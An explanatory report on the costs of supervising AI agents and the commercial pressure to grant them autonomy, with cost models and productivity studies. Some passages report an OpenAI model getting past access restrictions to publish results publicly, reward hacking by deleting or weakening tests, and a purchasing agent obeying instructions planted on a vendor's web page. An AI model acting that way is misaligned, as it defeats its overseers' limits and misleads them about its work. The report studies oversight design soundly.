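# Commercial pressure to give AI agents more autonomy, and the cost of withholding it

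## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy, or to withhold it?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as write. A chatbot asked about a bug describes a fix, while an agent opens the files, changes the code and runs the tests. Companies sell agents for programming, customer service, research and office work, promising that they will finish the job without somebody watching each step. Developers and users can limit an agent's autonomy by making it ask permission, blocking its access to certain systems, or training the underlying model differently. These limits take up people's time or leave work undone, and a company that accepts these drawbacks competes with companies that may not.

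### Agents, tool calls and autonomy

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the company that develops the Claude models and sells agents built on them, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents. A tool call is one use of a tool. The model writes a request, such as a command to run a test file. Ordinary software around the model executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before deciding what to request next. An agent's work is a chain of these calls. Limits can be applied at each call, because the surrounding software can pause, refuse or record the request.

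*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that pursues complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight. A closely supervised system would hardly count as an agent under that definition. The tool-based definition is more useful for asking what supervision costs, because it doesn't specify how much supervision an agent has.

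Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving, steering or checking its actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, in which the developer chooses how much an agent with a given model and tools does without its user. Anthropic's researchers attribute less control to the developer. They say autonomy in practice depends on the model (which may stop to ask a question), the user (who may approve everything without checking) and the product's design. The two accounts are compatible if the developer sets a range of autonomy and the user chooses a level within it, including whether to keep any limits that can be switched off.

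An agent's capability is separate from the autonomy it is given. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval before doing it. In this framework, an agent's capability limits how much autonomy a company could grant it. The company then chooses a level within that limit based on the risk, how easily someone can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them.

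Having many tools does not make an agent autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, unsupervised. It has high autonomy but very little power to affect anything. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more power and less autonomy.

### Four settings that vary separately

Engineers have long graded automation on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines, and the levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. A single scale is easy to communicate, but it combines settings that a developer can change separately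 and that carry different costs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, uses two measures, scoring the code that runs an agent for impact and for oversight. For questions of cost, it helps to separate four settings: how long the agent runs, which actions need approval, what it can access, and who checks the result.

Anthropic measures run length in Claude Code, its coding agent, as the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The much-quoted figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are easily confused with this measure, but they give the time a task would take a human, which can be quite different from the agent's running time.

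Approval requirements vary between agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records which actions need the user's explicit approval, whether that approval covers one action or all the following ones, and whether the user can withdraw it. A user who clicks "always allow" on the first prompt has formally approved every later action without reviewing any of them.

An agent's access consists of the files, networks, accounts and money it can reach. Some kinds of access let it gain more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

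The result may be checked by the person who asked for the work, a colleague, automated tests or another AI model, or it may not be checked at all. How hard the result is to check depends heavily on the field. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before they release it, whereas verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

### Approval limits and scope limits

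An affordance restriction is a limit on what a deployed agent may do, set outside the model's training. An approval limit requires the agent to get a person's permission before it acts. A scope limit makes an action impossible, for example because the tool is missing, the network is closed, or the spending cap has been reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a combination of the two, in which disallowed actions are blocked and sensitive ones are sent to the user for approval.

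Stix and colleagues use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities available to a system and "permissions" for what its operators authorise it to do with them. An agent might have access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any. For permissions, they recommend the old security principle of least privilege, which is to grant the minimum the task needs. In this report's terms, withholding access to the site or permission to post is a scope limit, and requiring a person to approve each post is an approval limit.

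With an approval limit, the agent can still take any action, but a person has to review each approval request. A scope limit requires no human attention while the agent runs, but the agent cannot do any part of the job that needs a blocked resource, so a person has to do that part or leave it undone.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls made through its public API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement.

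### One job in four settings

Suppose an online shop takes card payments through a payment library, which is ready-made code from a payments company. Someone asks an agent to update the library to the new version, which takes amounts in cents instead of dollars. Shop code that passes "20" for a $20 order would then charge the customer 20 cents. The model is the same in every row below.

| Setting | Runs until | Needs approval | Can reach | Who checks |
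|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests only | It has written its answer | Nothing, since it changes nothing | The code, to read | The developer, who makes each change |
| Asks before each command | The next command | Every command | The developer's machine | The developer, step by step |
| Works in an isolated copy | The job is finished | Nothing during the run | A copy of the code, no live payments | A reviewer, once, at the end |
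| Works alone and deploys | The new version is live | Nothing | The live shop and its payment credentials | Automated tests, then customers |

In assisted work, the agent only makes suggestions and a person carries out every step. The agent lists the lines to edit, and the developer edits them, runs the tests and releases the new version. The developer has a fair chance of noticing the change from dollars to cents while editing that line.

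When an agent asks before each command, it does the typing, but the developer has to approve every step, such as installing a new software version, editing a file or running the tests. If the job takes forty commands, the developer answers forty approval prompts and cannot do much else in between.

In the isolated copy, the agent runs all forty commands by itself. It has the code and some fake card numbers but no connection to real payments. It then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to the project. If the agent has missed the change of units, the reviewer may catch it. If the reviewer misses it too, the fault lies with a person who had the chance to check the changes.

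The agent that deploys does the same work and then puts the new version live. If the tests check only that a payment goes through, they pass, and the shop sells $20 goods for 20 cents until someone checks the takings. Zheng and colleagues class a coding agent that commits changes to a repository as reversible, unlike one that sends control commands to a chemical plant. Deploying to a live shop falls somewhere between the two, because the developer can restore the old code quickly but the shop still has to recover the missing money from its customers.

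When an agent goes from asking before each command to working in an isolated copy, it runs longer and asks for approval less often, but it can also access less than before. The change therefore doesn't fit on a single scale of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues would seem to place both arrangements on the same level, "eyes on", because either human approval or reversibility is enough to qualify. That level would not reflect the drop from forty interruptions to a single review.

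### Why anyone holds an agent back

The plainest reason to withhold autonomy is that agents make mistakes, and an unsupervised agent acts on them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. A second trial used better models and added another AI agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two trials are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the agent was competent at parts of the job and easy to talk into bad decisions, and that putting a second model in charge failed to prevent them.

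OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work for very long periods, and found that its persistence created more opportunities for unwanted actions. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI paused access and later restored it with a monitor that reviews the whole run, reasoning that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. An instruction in a prompt is therefore a weak limit, and any limit on an agent's scope depends on how well software enforces it.

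### Limits on how the model is trained

Another worry is what training teaches a model to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result. In mathematics and coding, a program can check each answer and return the reward, a method that *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits with the recent progress of reasoning models. For an agent, the score may arrive only after a long series of tool calls. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes current coding and research agents as trained end to end with reinforcement learning over many turns. Nobody has to grade the steps, but as tasks lengthen, a single reward at the end gives the model less and less information about each one, a central problem in *The Horizon Gap*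 (2026).

Scoring the result also puts no constraint on the method. If the reward for the payment job is that all tests pass, the agent can earn it by converting the amounts to cents or by deleting the test that fails. Deleting the test is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which the trained reward goes up while the real objective suffers. The survey of research agents calls it the common failure. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), deliberately produced an example. Its model wrote tests and then wrote code to satisfy them, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that almost any code would pass. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), had earlier found a milder problem in school mathematics, where models trained on final answers alone could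 reach right answers through wrong reasoning.

A training restriction is a limit on the objectives or methods used to train a model. One example is to reward only short tasks. At step $i$ of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the current step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training only on short tasks cuts the sum off after a few terms. Setting $\gamma$ to zero is the extreme version, which Farquhar and colleagues call myopic optimisation, and it leaves $r_i$ alone. Training then gives the model no incentive to weaken a test now in order to pass it later. It gives no incentive to do useful groundwork either.

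The other example, rewarding approved steps instead of results, is meant to give the agent a reason to do groundwork again. An overseer, human or AI, judges how useful each step is likely to be for the rest of the task, and that judgement becomes part of the reward. In the payment job, the agent would be rewarded for converting the amounts to cents because the overseer understands why that helps. The overseer must judge each step without seeing how it turned out, since otherwise the model would again learn to pursue the outcome. MONA combines this approval with myopic optimisation. It does not prevent a single bad step that looks good to the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that performance may suffer, because a model trained this way will also miss excellent strategies that its overseers cannot follow.

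Training restrictions change what a model tends to do, while affordance restrictions limit the effects its actions can have. For example, an agent that tends to misprice orders cannot misprice a live one without payment credentials, but it will still have that tendency if someone later gives it the credentials.

### Imposing a limit and sustaining it

The cost of limiting an AI agent is what the developer or user gives up as a result: hours spent on approval prompts and review, jobs the agent cannot finish, and performance lost by using a restricted training method. One can estimate this cost for a single company at a single time by assuming that no one else changes their behaviour.

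Keeping the limit in place takes further work. Users tire of prompts and turn them off. A customer asks for the agent to have access to one more system, and a rival advertises an agent that already has it. The shop that started with an isolated copy may find the reviews slow and let the agent deploy small updates, then larger ones. None of these changes has to be reckless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that access limits need continuing enforcement, and that the restrictions in place at launch are incomplete evidence of which restrictions will hold later.

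Stix and colleagues expect such limits to loosen. They argue that even operators who begin with great care will grant more affordances and permissions over time because of the prospect of economic gain, and that competition will add to the pressure. They present this as a forecast and give no figures. How strong this pressure is, and whether it acts equally on both kinds of restriction, are empirical questions. The two kinds do differ in who can lift them. A user can often lift an approval limit from a settings menu, and an administrator can widen an agent's access in an afternoon, but lifting a training restriction means training the model again.

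## Why does supervision reduce the value of an agent?

People hand a job to an agent to get the result without spending the time themselves, and supervising the agent uses up some of the time they hoped to save. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, build this into a score for personal agents:

$$\text{score} = U - \lambda P$$

Here $U$ is the value of the agent's work after its running costs, $P$ is the human effort of overseeing it, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that effort. Wu and colleagues measure $P$ relative to the effort of doing the job without an agent, so $P = 1$ means that supervising takes as much work as doing the job by hand. $P$ can exceed 1, and an agent that does everything correctly can still score badly if it needs too much supervision. They offer the score as a framework and call their detailed formulas illustrative.

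Supervision takes a person's attention, leaves the agent idle while it waits for an answer, and rules out work that would have run in parallel or overnight. A single figure for effort doesn't capture all of these effects, which can vary independently. For example, a prompt that takes ten seconds to answer can delay an agent for an hour if nobody is there to answer it.

### The person's attention

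*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 80 volunteers took to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, which gives a short description of the action. It took 23.4 seconds when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and 38.6 seconds when the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps.

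Reviewers sometimes need that log. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the earlier step shows that the request breaks the user's rule. But reading the log is slow and tiring. People who had it rated their workload at 44.3 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

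Checking finished work takes attention too. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that human inspection of code is no longer worthwhile, cites a figure of 10–15% for the share of working hours that developers at large organisations spend on reviews.

Each approval prompt may also make later reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and, by the three-hundredth routine approval, approves actions without checking them, including a dangerous one late in the queue. Asking about every action can then be less safe than asking about only a few risky ones. This result comes from running the model on scored data, not from observing people.

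### The agent's idle time

An agent that has asked for approval does nothing until someone answers, and the person can keep the wait short only by watching the screen. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that CowPilot, a supervised web-browsing agent, ran for 93.1 seconds on average on standard tasks, while people intervened for only 23.9 seconds. Even so, they gave a neutral answer when asked whether the agent had helped them finish faster. The paper attributes this to the agent's slow steps, and anyone who has to watch those steps loses that time too.

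The agent also waits between requests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers working with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request, then waited while the developer read the result, thought and typed the next request. These gaps are separate from those caused by approval prompts, which add similar waits in the middle of a job.

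Waiting for a person can also increase the cost of running an agent. Providers cache a session's history for a limited time, and reading it from the cache costs about a tenth as much as processing it again. Zhu and colleagues found that people often pause for longer than the cache lasts, so the model has to reprocess the history when they return.

### Work that never starts

One person can approve the steps of only a few agents at once, and can't approve any while asleep. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before each file write and shell command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) noted that this limits unattended work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro now leaves research agents running overnight, and engineers find finished pull requests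 to review in the morning. Anthropic chose this example and sells the setting that makes it possible, but the arrangement could not work if the agents stopped in the evening to ask for permission to edit a file.

Most deployed agents work in much shorter stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Timesheets don't record the work that agents might have done in longer runs, so this loss is easy to overlook.

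### An illustrative job of 60 actions

Suppose a job consists of 60 actions and takes an agent 30 minutes without interruption. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Supervision | Person's attention | Time until the job is done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Approval of every action, 20 seconds each | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Six prompts, each answered after ten minutes | About 2 minutes | 90 minutes |
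| One ten-minute review at the end | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

Twenty seconds is a reasonable guess because it falls between the 16.3 and 23.4 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for the two simpler prompts. If the reviewer reads a full log each time, at 38.6 seconds, the reviewer's time rises to about 39 minutes, which is more than the agent spends, and the whole job takes 69 minutes.

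Cutting the prompts from 60 to six saves the person 18 minutes of attention but makes the job 40 minutes slower, because they are doing something else when a prompt arrives. A company that counts only staff time would call this an improvement, but it is worse if a customer is waiting for the result.

In an eight-hour day, someone who approves every action can get through at most 24 such jobs, even if they do nothing else. Someone who reviews each job at the end can get through 48, given enough agents running in parallel. Overnight, an agent that needs approval for each action would stop at the first one, while an agent whose work is reviewed at the end could finish 16 jobs in eight hours and leave 160 minutes of reviewing for the morning.

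The single review seems to take little time partly because the example assumes ten minutes is enough. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by a developer between sending a change for review and submitting it. Replacing the ten minutes with an hour would bring the last row to 90 minutes as well.

A review at the end can also fail as a safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervision has to happen while the agent runs, because people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and some errors are irreversible by the time they review it. In the payment-library job, a final review is early enough while the changes are still in the isolated copy, but too late once the new version is live. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent.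 They missed silent defects but felt confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects.

A small survey suggests that many users dislike constant interruption but still want some supervision. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

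### A model of how much to review

How many of an agent's actions should a person review? Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat this as a problem of minimising cost. Let $a$ be the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of reviewing one action, and $h$ the expected harm of one unreviewed action, meaning the chance that it goes wrong times the damage if it does. The number $\beta$ says how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is

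$$T(a) = (1-a)c + a\,h(1+\beta a)$$

The $(1-a)c$ term is the cost of the reviews, and the rest is the harm from unreviewed actions. The factor $(1+\beta a)$ increases the harm from each unreviewed action as the share of such actions grows, because an error can pass through several more steps before anyone checks. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They suggest that a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

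If errors don't spread ($\beta = 0$), the cost is a straight line in $a$, so the best policy is at one end: review everything if $h > c$ and nothing if $h < c$. If they do spread, the line becomes a curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$T'(a) = -c + h + 2\beta h a = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

The second derivative, $2\beta h$, is positive, so this is a minimum. Darapaneni and colleagues work out three cases at $\beta = 1.5$. The costs in the last three columns come from putting the same numbers into the formula.

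| Harm relative to review cost ($h/c$) | Best unreviewed share ($a^*$) | Cost at $a^*$ | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73c | c | 0.75c |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99c | c | 2c |
| Above 1 | 0 | c | c | More than 2.5c |

The text describes the harm in the low-stakes case as a third of the review cost, but 0.78 corresponds to 0.3 of that cost, and a third would give 0.67.

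Finding the exact optimum saves little in either of the first two cases. For the low-stakes agent, the best policy costs 0.73c and dropping review costs 0.75c. For the medium-stakes agent, the best policy is barely cheaper than reviewing everything, while reviewing nothing doubles the cost. A company would mainly need to know whether it should be closer to full review or to none. The formula gives values of $a^*$ above 1 when $h$ is less than $c/(1+2\beta)$, or a quarter of the review cost at $\beta = 1.5$. Below that point the cheapest policy is to review nothing, although Darapaneni and colleagues say that full autonomy isn't worthwhile once errors spread.

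Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. They assume that harm per action rises linearly with the unreviewed share, and a different curve would put the optimum elsewhere. The formula also gives every action the same $h$, though reading a file and paying an invoice clearly differ. They therefore set a separate $a$ for each class of action, subject to two limits. The law may require review of some classes regardless of cost, and a company has only so many reviewers. When more actions need review than the staff can handle, the company has to hire more people or accept the harm.

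An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

### When reviewers miss errors

The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so a reviewed action does no harm. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading an agent's record of its steps missed small but consequential mistakes.

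Suppose reviewers catch a share $d$ of the harm, and leave aside the spread of errors ($\beta = 0$). A reviewed action then costs $c + (1-d)h$ and an unreviewed one costs $h$. Review is the cheaper choice only when

$$d \cdot h > c$$

If a reviewer catches every dangerous command, review is worthwhile once the harm $h$ exceeds the review cost $c$. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands ($d = 0.136$). At that rate, the harm has to exceed about seven times the review cost. An approval step that seems sensible may therefore cost more than it saves.

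Errors that spread lower this threshold, since catching one also prevents its consequences. If missed errors spread the same way as unreviewed ones, the first reviews are worthwhile when $d \cdot h(1+2\beta) > c$. At $\beta = 1.5$ and the same catch rate, harm of about 1.8 times the review cost is enough. The case for using poor reviewers therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which nobody has measured.

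Better reviewing usually takes longer, so $c$ and $d$ tend to rise together. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the conventional prompt caught 45% of the requests that broke the user's rules. Those using the researchers' interface, which shows in one sentence the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, caught 75.8% but took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. Dividing time by catch rate gives the expected harm above which review is worthwhile, equivalent to 36 seconds of the reviewer's time for the conventional prompt and 44 seconds for the new interface. Once the expected harm of an action exceeds about 55 seconds' worth of time, the new interface's higher catch rate justifies the extra time it takes.

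People would probably catch a smaller share of malicious requests in everyday use. The participants had come to review requests, half of which were malicious, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row. Only 20 participants used each interface, and the new one's advantage over the plain log, where people caught 67.5% of malicious requests, could be due to chance.

Reviewers also refuse good actions. In the same study, they refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 14.2% with the new interface. If reviewers wrongly refuse a share $f$ of good actions and each refusal causes lost or repeated work worth $v$, then, when bad actions are rare, review is worthwhile only if $d \cdot h > c + f \cdot v$. Careful reviewers may catch more errors but also cause more work to be redone.

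### The autonomy budget

The delegation model puts a price on reviews and on harm, but the agent's own spending doesn't appear in it. Bhati adds this in what he calls an autonomy budget. Each task draws on money, on the amount of risk the organisation will tolerate, and on human attention, and the agent should get only as much autonomy as all three allow. Among the possible ways to carry out a task, the organisation picks the one with the highest value of

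$$\mathbb{E}[V] - w_C C - w_L\,\mathbb{E}[L] - w_H H$$

where $V$ is the value of work that passes every required check, $C$ is spending, $L$ is the loss from failures and $H$ is human attention. The organisation chooses the weights $w$, and security rules apply whatever the total. Bhati presents the budget as a proposal that still needs testing.

Under-delegation, in his terms, means using an expensive engineer for repetitive, well-tested work that an agent could do safely. Over-delegation means letting an agent use millions of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and fill a long review queue on tasks that are hard to verify or could do wide damage. An agent that runs all night without a prompt may create more checking than its work is worth, so over-delegation can use up people's attention as well as their tolerance for risk.

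Bhati's formula, like Wu and colleagues' score, counts attention purely as a loss. But *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which looks at how developers divide supervision between themselves and their agents, found that some kept part of it because handing it over had its own drawbacks, and to maintain their understanding of the work. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 users named losing that understanding as a leading concern. Someone who will have to repair the code next year spends part of each hour of review learning how it works, so subtracting the whole hour overstates what they lose by supervising.

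## How much more work gets done when agents run unsupervised?

To measure how much work supervision prevents, researchers would need to compare the same agent on similar jobs under heavier and lighter supervision. Most studies instead compare people who have agents with people who don't, or a newer tool with an older one, so their results mix the effect of lighter supervision with the effect of better models and tools. Most are also about programming, where logs record every change.

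### Autonomous agents on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents take a whole task, work on a remote machine and return a pull request. Nobody supervises them during the run, but a person still reviews the result before merging it, as with the isolated copy in the payment-library example.

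The researchers dated each developer's first use of a tool from Microsoft's internal records and from traces in public code, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. The one-year gap keeps the comparison group free of people who use AI without leaving a trace. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because the first weeks include a burst of experimenting. A commit is a recorded bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

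| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228.2% | +35.9% | +11.0% | +13.6% | +10.2% |
| Interactive agents | +741.3% | +109.1% | +65.5% | +25.5% | +20.3% |
| Autonomous agents | +658.3% | +33.6% | +71.8% | +13.8% | Not estimated |
| Sum | +1,627.8% | +178.6% | +148.3% | +52.9% | +30.5% |

The study's headline gains in commits of 40%, 140% and 180% are rounded running totals of the second column. Its 30% gain in releases includes no contribution from autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Comparing 180% with 30% therefore overstates how much of the gain is lost before release. However, the gain also shrinks between pull requests and projects, where the study has estimates for all three tools.

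Demirer and colleagues estimate that autonomous agents alone added 33.6% to commits and 71.8% to pull requests. They count an agent's commit in full even if the developer would otherwise have written the same code. They also attribute every change in human-written commits to interactive agents, so the estimate for interactive agents falls when an autonomous agent's commit replaces a human one. The split between the two kinds of agent is therefore less certain than their combined effect.

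The gain in commits from autonomous agents also varied widely around the average. Commits rose 105% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made about 0.3 a week, but only 7% among the most active quarter, who had made about 20 a week. A company whose staff program all day would probably see a gain closer to 7%.

People tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate all of these estimates. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. The 109% estimate for interactive agents is far above this limit, but the 33.6% estimate for autonomous agents is much closer.

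The data cover only public projects. In November 2025, the researchers' method identified 24.2% of all users of GitHub's autonomous agent, though it captured 72.9% of what those users did with it. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

### Why extra code leads to few extra releases

The study models software production as a chain of stages. The stages follow the columns of the table above, with an extra one for files between lines of code and commits. Each stage combines what arrives from the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing the changes or deciding what to ship. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and the effort at this stage stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor

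$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra input can replace effort at this stage. Extra code largely makes up for a shortage of reviewing when $\sigma$ is above 1, but is almost useless without extra reviewing when $\sigma$ is close to 0. Demirer and colleagues fitted both numbers to the autocomplete results and got $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which makes $\rho = -3$.

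With these values, doubling the input to a stage gives

$$G = (0.75 \times 2^{-3} + 0.25)^{-1/3} \approx 1.43$$

A 100% increase shrinks to 43% at the first stage, 25% at the second and 17% at the third. If the input grows without limit, $A^{-3}$ falls to zero and $G$ approaches $0.25^{-1/3}$, or about 1.59. The next stage can therefore grow by at most 59% if the effort there stays the same, however much code agents write.

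The formula also gives a rough estimate of the value missing from the table. Pull requests are up by 76.5% without autonomous agents and by 148.3% with them. From these figures, the formula predicts that projects rise by 37% without autonomous agents and 50% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points, which is close to the measured 13.8. For releases, the next stage, the predicted gains are 23% and 28%, so by this estimate autonomous agents would add about five percentage points.

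That figure depends on numbers fitted to autocomplete alone, and the formula underestimates the combined effect of autocomplete and interactive agents on releases, giving 23% when the measured effect was 30.5%. The formula also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. Developers could instead spend the time they save by not watching an agent on testing and releasing software, which would make the gain larger. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their effort, and call the exercise suggestive.

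Software releases can increase without a matching increase in use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users have limited attention for new ones. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

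### Pull requests inside companies

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), Cursor's own account of the study, reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the editor's default mode, relative to the trend at organisations not using Cursor at the time. The size of the pull requests did not change significantly, so the increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The share that developers undid did not change significantly either.

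Companies that adopted Cursor early may have been speeding up for other reasons, such as hiring or a new product. The new default also changed what the tool could do and how closely people supervised it, so the 39% is an estimate of what agents add through both changes combined.

A merged pull request also doesn't guarantee lasting value. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated by Claude Code, but notes that quality could still decline over months as such changes accumulate.

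*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one mid-sized software company over a longer period, using its AI usage logs and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

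Some of that increase did not come from an individual's use of AI. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, and with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with further use. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

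The two large studies explain the growing gains differently. Demirer and colleagues attribute them mainly to better models, because the effect among early users of Claude Code levelled off for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The other study, by He and colleagues, found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

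Meanwhile, people at the company reviewed a smaller share of the code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. On that scale, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the period, up from about 19%.

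The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

He and colleagues count the change in reviewing as part of the effect of AI adoption, so some of the extra output may come from lighter reviewing. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code.

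Auto mode allows a more direct comparison because it hands approvals to an automated check and leaves the rest of Claude Code much the same. Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The announcement does not give the comparison group, the period, or these users' output before they switched.

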